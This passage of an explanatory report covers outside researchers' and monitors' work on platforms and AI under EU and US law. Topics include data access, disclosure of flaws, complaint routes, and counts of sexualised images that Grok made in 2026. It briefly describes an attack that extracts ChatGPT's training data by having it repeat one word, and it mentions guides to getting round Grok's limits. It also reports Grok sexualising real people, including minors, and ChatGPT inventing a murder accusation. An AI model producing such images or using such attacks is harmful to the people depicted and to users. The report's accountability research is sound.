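Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but researchers may also request data that the catalogues leave out. This matters because the catalogues have been superficial so far, according to Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, speaking at a conference in September 2026 (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). The law also never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this gap by reading the word to mean aggregated, anonymised, ready-made datasets. On that reading, a request for internal moderation guidelines would fail.

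### A year of applications

The application portal opened at the end of October 2025. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They wanted user reports, internal moderation guidelines, and posts that TikTok's research interface failed to return. In February 2026 the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven criteria.

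In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) acknowledge their own mistakes. They applied before the regulators had published guidance, and treated the application like a grant proposal when it was a legal procedure. They also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The team could not get through the procedure even though two members had taken part in a pilot of it, so a small charity without a legal department has little chance.

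Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had yet obtained access, according to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). In mid-September Weller told an audience that regulators still hadn't approved any applications. By then the normal 80 working days had passed for all 49, so regulators had presumably rejected each one, extended its deadline or asked for more work. Weller said applicants go through several rounds of questions before a regulator considers approval.

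Some of this is because any new procedure is slow, and most of the work falls on one Irish regulator. But language and paperwork have also caused problems elsewhere. *Regulating pressing systemic risks* describes 27 data requests across all EU member states, none of which produced meaningful data. One authority claimed it could not accept requests in a foreign language.

The public-data route works better, though how well depends heavily on the platform. Bruns, reporting on another talk, says X rejects about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about the same share. Approval doesn't guarantee useful data. Goanta and Iamnitchi call TikTok's research interface "mysteriously incomplete and buggy", and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access. AliExpress avoided that outcome by making binding commitments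 to the Commission, some of them about research data.

Until this year, these rights did not cover any chatbot as a separate service. The Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because the DSA has no category for AI services. Researchers could now ask how many people put election questions to it, a figure that outside audits have lacked. OpenAI might argue that conversations without a web search fall outside the designation, but nobody has tested this yet.

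### The fine on X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission issued its first penalty under the DSA, fining X €120 million. According to a Commission statement republished by IT-Online, the fine was for the deceptive design of X's blue checkmarks, poor transparency about advertising and insufficient data access for researchers.

X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to join the case on their side. Its objections, set out in *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026), concern the EU's power over American companies and the decision to hold Musk personally liable, not whether X gave researchers the data. The next day, with the case still pending, the Commission replied that it was ready to defend the fine in court (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend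 its stand against X*, 2026). If X wins on jurisdiction or liability, the court could annul the decision without settling what a platform owes researchers.

### Bans, lawsuits and visas

Many audit methods break a company's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited independent evaluation of most sensitive model flaws. Someone who tests whether a chatbot will give out instructions for self-harm looks to the company like any other user who breaks the rules, and may lose their account before finishing the test. The paper also warns that researchers can avoid a topic because they don't know whether the company will punish them.

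In 2021, AlgorithmWatch closed a project that used feeds donated by volunteers to study which posts Instagram favoured, including far-right political content before the German election. Facebook, which owned Instagram, had told the group that it was breaching the terms of service. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action that it could not afford to fight. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its terms. AlgorithmWatch used the episode to campaign for the data access rules now in the EU's Digital Services Act.

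In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British-American campaign group that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X claimed that CCDH had scraped the site in breach of its terms and gained improper access to data from an analytics firm, and that this had cost X millions in advertising. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case, finding that X was trying to punish CCDH for its speech. X appealed. A charity has to spend time and money defending itself even if the lawsuit fails, and most charities have less money for lawyers than CCDH.

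Governments can also put pressure on monitors. In December 2025 the US State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. They were Imran Ahmed, the British chief executive of CCDH; the head of the Global Disinformation Index in Britain; the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner. Ahmed, a legal US resident, sued, and a judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him. A visa ban can keep campaigners away from funders, conferences and the companies they study, although they can still test chatbots from abroad.

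More often, companies withdraw the tools. X ended free access to its research interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, a year later. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Meta has since agreed to new protections for American teenagers and asks who will be able to check independently whether they work. Boutopoulou was lead author of a British taskforce's report on the subject. The taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

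A lack of money limits outside monitors even when nobody opposes them. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics describe funding for non-profit auditors as limited and unsustainable. A group that depends on two or three grants may have to drop a long-running study if one funder changes priorities, and harms that interest no funder may go unexamined. The two groups proposed paying for outside audits from the supervisory fees that large platforms already owe the Commission, with safeguards so that funding would not depend on the platforms' goodwill.

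### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Privacy is a serious concern, because a volunteer who donates an Instagram feed also hands over posts by friends who never agreed to take part. But companies have also used privacy to justify restrictions it did not require. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from volunteers' feeds, and cited its privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission publicly replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

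Weller also found it inconsistent that platforms call their data too sensitive for researchers but sell data to paying customers. This is a good argument when a platform refuses access to public posts, but a weaker one for private messages or abuse reports, which platforms do not normally sell. The DSA's secure systems are a better solution for those records, because researchers can analyse them without taking them away.

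Trade secrets are a better reason to put conditions on access than to refuse it. Under the DSA's rules, a platform's commercial interests can affect how researchers see data but don't automatically justify withholding it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. These outsiders sign contracts, though, and can lose business if they leak the material. A volunteer has less to lose, so a company can reasonably ask for more safeguards before sharing internal documents with volunteers.

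The security argument is strongest for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a company can't take back a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the company's premises or use remote tools that allow white-box tests without handing over the weights. Security is a poor reason to forbid people from measuring a public product's errors, since a criminal gains nothing from learning, for example, that a chatbot gives the wrong registration deadline.

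### Safe harbours and flaw disclosure

The 2024 safe harbour paper proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people who test their products in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts. Testers would have to follow published rules, such as avoiding harm to users and reporting what they find. Independent reviewers could decide who qualifies, so that a company could not admit only friendly researchers. Brundage and colleagues support a narrower version that protects testers only if they follow good practice and does not excuse those who cause real damage.

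The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to give independent evaluators free access and not to retaliate against those who comply with certain conditions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. But these commitments cover evaluators who apply to a company and are accepted, so a journalist with an ordinary account may gain little from them.

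American law offers less. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue them. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office rejected a request to exempt research on bias and other harms in generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over accounts, which a copyright exemption would not change.

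Coordinated flaw disclosure covers what happens after a tester finds a flaw. In cybersecurity, a researcher typically reports a flaw privately, gives the company a fixed period to repair it, and then publishes. AI researchers have borrowed the practice. In 2023 a team that included Google DeepMind researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever would eventually make it output passages of its training data, some with personal details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

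Many AI companies run schemes for reporting flaws, but these have mostly concentrated on security holes, so someone who finds that a model underrates women's CVs may have nowhere obvious to send the evidence. The usual reporting procedure is also designed for a flaw in one company's product, whereas a prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on its competitors too. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a central body to pass each report to every developer affected.

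Waiting periods also suit some flaws better than others. Publishing a working method for extracting personal data could hurt people before the company has fixed the flaw. But if a tester finds in September that a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline, a 90-day wait would last until after a November election.

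## How does a finding get from an outside monitor to a regulator?

A company may fix a flaw once a tester reports it. If it won't, the tester needs to reach someone with legal power over the company, and there are several ways to do that.

| Route | Who can use it | What the recipient must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under the DSA | Users of the service, or an organisation acting for them | Assess it, send it to another country's regulator where appropriate, and keep the complainant informed | None |
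| Trusted flagger notice | Accredited organisations, for illegal content only | The platform (not a regulator) must deal with it first | "Without undue delay" |
| Data protection complaint | The person the data describe, or a non-profit acting for them | Investigate as far as appropriate and report back | News of progress within three months, but none for a decision |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Anyone | Take it into account when supervising the market | None |
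| Expert alert under the EU AI Act | Only the scientific panel that advises the Commission | Nothing specific, though the Commission may investigate | None |
| Consumer complaint to a US agency or state attorney general | Anyone | Usually nothing | Usually none |
| Lawsuit | Someone with a legal claim, or in some cases an organisation | The court must rule unless the parties settle | Often takes years |

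A monitor can also publish and hope that a politician or prosecutor takes an interest.

### DSA complaints and the road to Ireland

A German user who thinks a platform is breaking the DSA complains to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator. If the platform's EU base is in another country, the Bundesnetzagentur can send the complaint to the coordinator there. Only the European Commission can enforce the rules on systemic risks, so a complaint about those may then have to go to the Commission.

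The German coordinator received 2,033 DSA complaints in 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Activity report 2025* (2026). It forwarded 255 of them abroad, including 237 to Ireland. Staff had to translate these into English and enter them in the EU's shared system by hand. The coordinator also opened 26 procedures against companies within its own jurisdiction. It imposed no fines, but it closed eight procedures during the year after the companies promptly fixed the problem.

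Other countries show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. PTAC, the Latvian coordinator, sent 20 of its 59 complaints abroad in 2025, 14 of them to Ireland. Dutch complaints rose from 256 to 727 in a year (MLex, *Dutch regulator reports threefold jump in digital services complaints in 2025*). Euronews (2025) reported that the Dutch regulator had trouble passing complaints on, partly because some countries had not yet set up a coordinator.

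Some groups complain directly to the European Commission. *Who speaks and who is heard* (Correia de Carvalho and Griffin, 2026) gives two examples from 2024. In February, four organisations complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people using sensitive data. The Commission sent questions to LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, 17 days later, and LinkedIn withdrew the targeting option in June. In May, the European consumer organisation BEUC complained about the shopping platform Temu, and the Commission added Temu to its list of very large platforms about two weeks later. The complaint probably mattered less in Temu's case, because being added to the list depends on a platform's number of users.

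### Trusted flaggers report to platforms

National coordinators accredit trusted flaggers for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. The European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* explains that flaggers send their notices to the platform, which must give them priority but still decides what to remove. Flaggers can use this channel only for content they consider illegal. They could use it to report a sexual deepfake of an MEP, but not to submit evidence that an algorithm recommends extreme but legal videos.

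Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) interviewed staff at seven of these organisations for *There is literally zero funding*. One had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Another used to email long lists of links to Meta, but now has to submit them 20 at a time. A third had filed dozens of reports but could find fewer than ten of them in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Some interviewees suspected that platforms were recording removals as breaches of their own terms of service, which would hide the flaggers' work and understate how much illegal content they had found.

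Of the 46 organisations accredited at the time, these were the ones that answered a single email, and the frustrated ones may have been keener to talk. Other flaggers' reports are more favourable. e-Enfance (2026), a French child protection group, ranks platforms on six levels and puts Meta and TikTok at the top because they have a dedicated portal and track each notice. Point de Contact, another French flagger, sent 29,640 notices in 2025, and platforms removed the content in 97% of cases, according to Better Internet for Kids. Removal helps the people depicted, but it doesn't explain why the platform failed to find the image first, which a regulator needs to know to judge the platform's systems.

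### Complaints and alerts under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 85 of the AI Act has let anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, the body that checks whether products comply with the law. The complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so outside monitors can use this route. But the article sets no deadline and doesn't require the authority to report back.

For now, monitors can also complain about fewer breaches of the Act. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, The National Law Review reported that month. A complaint that a CV-screening tool breaches those duties would have to wait until December 2027, although employment and data protection law already apply. Monitors can already complain about practices the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.

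Article 90, which applies from the same date as Article 85, covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. It lets the Commission's scientific panel of independent experts send a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can then demand documents or evaluate the model. A charity can send evidence to the panel but cannot issue an alert. Companies that build products on someone else's model also have a right to complain to the Commission's AI Office, but outside monitors do not.

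### noyb's complaints about ChatGPT

Complainants have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. If the authority ignores a complaint or gives no update on it for three months, the complainant can go to court. A non-profit can represent the complainant, and noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, does this on a large scale. In autumn 2026, noyb reported 890 cases on its website, 408 of them pending.

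Two of noyb's cases concern false statements by ChatGPT. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argues that this applies to a chatbot's answers. The first complainant, a public figure, asked ChatGPT for his date of birth and repeatedly got a wrong answer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). noyb complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024. In September the authority decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and in January 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaint-handling unit. The case was still pending 19 months after filing, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

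The second case is more serious. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported that ChatGPT had falsely told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had killed two of his sons and gone to prison for 21 years. noyb filed his complaint in Norway in March 2025 (noyb, 2025). The Irish authority had taken the lead by the end of June, but noyb still listed the case as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

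noyb published a screenshot of the answer but not the full conversation. The Decoder, an AI news site, could not reproduce the claim in ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and pointed out that Holmen's earlier questions might have influenced the answer. Press coverage collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says that the false answers stopped after OpenAI updated the model, so a failed attempt to reproduce them proves little. The Irish authority can demand OpenAI's records, which would be better evidence than either the screenshot or a later test.

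Both cases ended up in Ireland because OpenAI set up a subsidiary there in February 2024. The GDPR generally puts the authority in a company's main EU country in charge of cross-border cases. The Cross-Border Data Forum, a policy research group, suggests the move may have absorbed or frozen investigations elsewhere. It found no European authority other than Italy's that had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period.

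Ireland does resolve some complaints. The Data Protection Commission (2025) settled one against OpenAI filed in the Netherlands in October 2023. The complaint took six months to reach Ireland, and the settlement record is dated 19 months after the filing. A settlement can satisfy the complainant without deciding whether a chatbot maker must correct false statements about other people.

From April 2027, a new EU regulation will generally give authorities 12 to 15 months to finish cross-border cases, with extensions for complex ones.

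### Facebook's housing advertisements

American law gives outsiders fewer rights against a slow agency, but more scope to sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accepts complaints from anyone and uses them to spot patterns, but does not resolve individual cases. State attorneys general can demand documents and sue companies under state consumer law, and they choose which complaints to pursue. Housing discrimination complaints follow a more formal procedure. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) must investigate complaints from affected people or groups, normally within 100 days, and can also open a complaint itself.

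In October 2016, reporters at ProPublica bought a Facebook advertisement in a housing category and excluded people Facebook had labelled as having an "affinity" with African Americans, Asian Americans or Hispanics. Facebook approved it within 15 minutes, although US law has banned discriminatory housing advertisements since 1968. Facebook promised to stop advertisers doing this.

A year later, ProPublica reporters checked by buying dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as African Americans, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. Facebook approved every one, and the company admitted that its enforcement had failed.

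The National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued Facebook in March 2018, after running their own tests with a made-up property company. HUD filed its own complaint that August, and the Justice Department filed a statement supporting the groups' case. In March 2019 Facebook settled with the groups and several other claimants. It paid just under $5 million and agreed to stop letting advertisers target housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode.

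HUD formally charged Facebook nine days later, more than seven months after filing its complaint. It alleged that Facebook's own delivery system also discriminated when selecting who would see an advertisement. Muhammad Ali and other academics published evidence of this shortly afterwards. They had bought advertisements aimed at broad audiences and found that Facebook still showed some of them disproportionately to one race or gender.

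The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022, almost six years after ProPublica's first story. Meta, Facebook's parent company, paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. More importantly, it agreed to build a system to reduce racial and gender differences between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and those who saw it. An outside reviewer would check the results.

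ProPublica's original test couldn't have justified that remedy, because it only showed which groups advertisers could exclude. But it was easy to repeat and it showed a practice that the law specifically banned, so civil rights groups and officials had a clear place to start.

European groups are also turning to courts. Many of the people Correia de Carvalho and Griffin consulted considered litigation one of the most promising ways to influence how the DSA works. Legal experts generally think the DSA's rules on systemic risk are too flexible for private parties to enforce directly, so groups sue over more precise duties. In October 2025 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom won an order requiring Meta to let users in the Netherlands make a chronological feed their default. But lawsuits cost money, and a loss can set a precedent that helps the company.

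### Meta's chatbots and children

Publicity can bring a response much faster. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots had engaged in sexual role-play with test accounts registered to teenagers. Meta dismissed the tests as manufactured. In August Reuters revealed an internal Meta rulebook that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

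Officials reacted within weeks of the Reuters story:

- The next day, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and demanded drafts of the rules.
- Four days after the story, the Texas attorney general announced an investigation into whether Meta and another company, Character.AI, had deceptively marketed chatbots as mental health tools.
- Eleven days after it, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children, and cited what had come out about Meta's rules.
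- Four weeks after it, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots.

It is hard to say how much of this Reuters caused, because a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America had already complained in June to the FTC and state attorneys general about "therapist" chatbots on Meta's and Character.AI's services. The Texas investigation covered the same companies and much the same problem, so the complaint may have contributed to it.

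The FTC orders were for a study, not a prosecution, and such studies can be slow. An earlier study of social media companies' use of data began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024.

Meta acted before any of these authorities had reached a decision. In late August it said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. By then it also faced lawsuits over child safety, so the reporting was only one source of pressure. The rulebook was harder to dismiss than the Journal's tests because it recorded what Meta's own staff had approved.

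### What regulators say they relied on

On 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the case, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. Some of the advertisements used AI-generated images or video of public figures to promote fake investments. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of deceptive advertisements that people in the EU saw billions of times.

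According to the press release, the Commission used "publicly available external evidence", Meta's replies to its questions, and complaints that came through the Irish, Czech and Austrian coordinators. Complaints to national regulators can therefore contribute to a major case. But the release names no charity, newsroom or researcher. In November 2025, Reuters had reported on internal Meta documents projecting that about 10% of the company's 2024 revenue would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The Reuters report may be part of the external evidence, but outsiders can't tell.

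The European Commission was similarly general about its evidence in February 2026, when it made a preliminary finding against TikTok's addictive design. It listed TikTok's own documents, scientific research and interviews with experts. A month later, the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) noted that the findings were still unpublished.

*The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) examines the same problem in the case that later led to X's €120 million fine. The Commission sent X a formal request for information in October 2023 and opened proceedings in December. The paper compares the press release about the request with the decision to open proceedings and finds largely the same concerns in both. The Commission had not published the request itself, X's answers or the interviews with experts, so the paper could not examine them or show which evidence persuaded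 the Commission.

National regulators are sometimes more open about their sources. When Coimisiún na Meán opened an investigation into X's complaint system in November 2025, it wrote that its own concerns were "supplemented by information provided by an NGO, HateAid and a user complaint" (Coimisiún na Meán, 2025).

### Should regulators tell monitors more?

Correia de Carvalho and Griffin held a workshop with 14 people from civil society in April 2025 and conducted 21 interviews. They deliberately included journalists, a content moderators' union and groups outside Brussels. Several participants had answered official consultations and never learned whether anyone had used their work. Some suspected the Commission of picking out evidence that supported its existing plans.

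Groups' experiences varied with their money, contacts and subject. Well-connected groups working on the Commission's priorities, such as disinformation, found it easier to get its attention than the moderators' union or groups concerned with violence against minorities. One interviewee had heard that the Commission didn't want "anecdotal evidence", a preference that would favour organisations that can afford large quantitative studies. But two interviewees praised the Commission's engagement or felt heard, and a representative of a digital rights group said that formal complaints had probably been its most successful tactic, producing small but concrete changes.

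The study focused on online hate and abuse. Because it records participants' experiences rather than what regulators did with their submissions, it is good evidence that monitors often don't know what happened to their work, but not that regulators ignored it.

Regulators have sound reasons for some of this silence. Companies give them trade secrets, and the law binds officials to professional secrecy. A careless disclosure during an investigation could also help a company argue that the process was unfair. A fine has to hold up in court, where the company's lawyers will attack any weakness in a charity's method, so it is safer for a regulator to collect the evidence again using its own powers. An outside finding can therefore prompt a case without appearing in the decision.

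These reasons don't justify keeping everything secret. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called it maladministration when the Commission presumed that X's entire risk assessment was confidential. Meta can now examine the documents in the Commission's file on scam advertisements, but the people who complained have no equivalent right.

Once a case is over, a regulator could tell a monitor whether its evidence was useful, or why it wasn't, without revealing anything about the company. That would help a small charity decide whether to repeat a study or change its method. A regulator can also name a source at the start of a case, as the Irish announcement did, but it should ask the source first. The US visa bans on HateAid's two leaders came about six weeks after that announcement. There is no evidence that the Irish case led to the bans, but some groups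 may prefer to help a regulator anonymously.

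## What did outside research achieve in the Grok image case of 2026?

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in other people's photographs. Grok posted the altered images publicly, so outsiders could collect and count them. Grok's maker, xAI, also owned X. Both companies now belong to Elon Musk's SpaceX, and xAI is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.

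### From an editing button to a paywall

Grok could already produce nudity on its own website, where xAI had added a "spicy mode" in August 2025. In December X let users edit any posted image with Grok in one click. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in their New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

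Officials reacted while people were still making the images. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, after two members of parliament raised the matter. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, asked X for an explanation on 5 January. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down child abuse imagery, said it had found "criminal imagery" of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, PoliticsHome reported. On 8 January the European Commission told X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

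That night X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that verified users requested 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. On 14 January X said that Grok's account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing.

### Four counts of the images

AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok had made for about 8,500 users and used Google's Gemini model to label them. Gemini labelled 53% of the images as showing people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people as women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. The collection was neither complete nor a random sample, and Bouchaud did not generalise beyond it.

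Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person addressing Grok had not written the original post. This is the strongest evidence about consent from any of the counts, but it is indirect. Using a classifier, Bouchaud estimated that a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, so many of the others may have been ordinary questions. AI Forensics' later policy brief describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which the original report does not support.

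Genevieve Oh, an independent deepfake researcher, examined what Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Bloomberg reported that Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour. The five leading websites for such material averaged 79 an hour.

The New York Times obtained its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Its reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and the other to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

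The same day, 22 January, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued over the group's hate speech research, published a higher estimate. Its report, *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), puts the number of sexualised images at about three million, including 23,000 that appear to show children.

| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
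|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000, not a random sample | 53% showed people in minimal attire |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours on 5 and 6 January | Posts by Grok's account | About 6,700 sexualised images an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, all from 1 to 7 January | At least 1.8 million sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 | About 3 million sexualised images of anyone |

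The last three results average about 160,000, 200,000 and 273,000 images a day. They agree on the order of magnitude, which matters because the Center had a long-running dispute with Musk, and X could otherwise have dismissed the Center's number as a campaigner's exaggeration.

The newspaper's 41% is still 24 percentage points below the Center's 65%, partly because the newspaper counted only women. If women made up 81% of the Center's images too, as they did among the people in minimal attire in Bouchaud's collection, the Center's figure for women would be about 53%. The remaining 12 percentage points probably come from the groups' different criteria for which images to count. The Center counted any photorealistic image of a person in swimwear, underwear or similarly revealing clothing, along with sexual poses and fluids.

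### How 12,995 images became three million

The Center's researchers drew 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced in 11 days. Their AI tool labelled 12,995 of these, about 65%, as sexualised. The published estimates imply a more precise total of about 4,621,000 images, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X.

- All sexualised images: 12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million
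- Sexualised images of children: 101 × 231 ≈ 23,300

A different random sample would have given slightly different numbers. The standard error of a sampled share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the sample size. Here it is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points. The 95% margin is roughly twice that, 0.66 points, or about 30,000 images. Allowing only for sampling error, the total would be between 2.97 and 3.03 million.

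The estimate for children is less precise because it rests on only 101 images. For a rare event, the margin of error depends mainly on how many cases the researchers found. A count of 101 has a 95% range of roughly 82 to 123, which scales up to between 19,000 and 28,000 images.

But these margins don't account for labelling errors. The Center reports an F1 score of 95% for the tool that identified sexualised images. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that really are sexualised, with recall (or sensitivity), the share of sexualised images that the tool flags. If both are 95%, false alarms and misses cancel out and the total is right. However, the F1 score would also be 95% if the tool missed nothing but was wrong about 9.5% of the images it flagged, and the true total would then be 2.7 million. If it instead raised no false alarms but missed 9.5% of sexualised images, the score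 would be the same and the true total would be 3.3 million.

So the classifier's errors could have shifted the total by about 300,000 in either direction, ten times the sampling error. A larger sample would not have helped, because the classifier would have made the same mistakes. Publishing precision and recall separately would have let readers correct the estimate.

Sexualised images of children were so rare that wrongly flagging one image in 200 would have produced about 100 false cases in the sample, as many as the Center found in total. To remove such errors, the researchers reviewed the images by hand and kept only those in which the person was clearly under 18. The review could not catch images of children that the AI-assisted search had missed, and it left out teenagers whose age was unclear, so the figure of 23,000 is more likely to be too low than too high.

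The Center did not look at the prompts or the original photographs. It states that it could not tell how many images were made without consent, or how many started from a picture that was already sexualised. Its count would include images of users who asked Grok to show them in a swimsuit, and photorealistic images of people Grok had invented.

Later accounts quickly dropped that caveat. An AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident-monitoring site, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all three million images non-consensual. Other accounts reported the 23,000 as "at least 23,000" items of child sexual abuse material. The Center's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and its definition of a sexualised image is wider than most legal definitions of abuse material. Bouchaud's data on replies make it likely that a great many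 of the images were made without consent, but nobody measured the share.

### Two different figures for children

AI Forensics reported that 2% of its images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. That figure covers young people in any clothing, including teenagers whom Gemini judged to be exactly 18. The Center counted only sexualised images of people who were clearly under 18, and its figure was 0.5%. The gap therefore does not mean that AI Forensics found abusive images of children four times as often.

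Bouchaud went through the 2% by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. That is 0.15% of the collection, less than a third of the Center's share. Chance can't explain the difference between 30 and 101 images in two samples of 20,000. Timing may explain some of it, since most of Bouchaud's period fell before the surge of 31 December. The definitions also differed, and Bouchaud's collection was not random.

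Bouchaud reported a small number but gave details that the Center's estimate lacks. In most of the other examples of young people, a teenage girl had posted a photograph of herself with a harmless request, such as to be drawn as a ballerina, and men had then replied with sexual or degrading requests. Grok complied each time. This sequence is more useful to a regulator than a percentage because it shows the step at which a safeguard was missing.

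### What X fixed and what it left

AI Forensics repeated its measurement on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. The total number of images had also dropped after X introduced the paywall, so the number of such images must have fallen proportionally more than their share.

This is good evidence that something changed on X, but it doesn't show which measure worked. X had restricted Grok to paying users a few days earlier, and they may have made different requests from other users. The result also depends on what counts as minimal attire. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which a classifier might or might not count. X was also slow to remove what Grok had already posted. On 15 January, 29% of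 the images of children in the Center's sample were still online, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The restrictions on X did not apply to Grok's own website and app. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations from the website and app and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. The content was far more explicit than anything Grok's account had posted on X. The policy brief does not explain how AI Forensics selected the conversations, so they show what Grok would produce there but not how often. Some images appeared to depict minors. AI Forensics reported them to French regulators and to Point de Contact, the trusted flagger that handles such material in France.

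Outsiders kept checking Grok for the rest of the year. Reuters reporters found that it still produced sexualised images of people even after being told that those people had not consented. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok.com, as well as public guides to getting round the restrictions (Clubic, *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis*, 2026). In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). These checks establish that the problem persisted, but none repeated the January measurement, so they don't show whether it was growing or shrinking.

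### Where the investigations stand

| Authority | Start | What has happened since |
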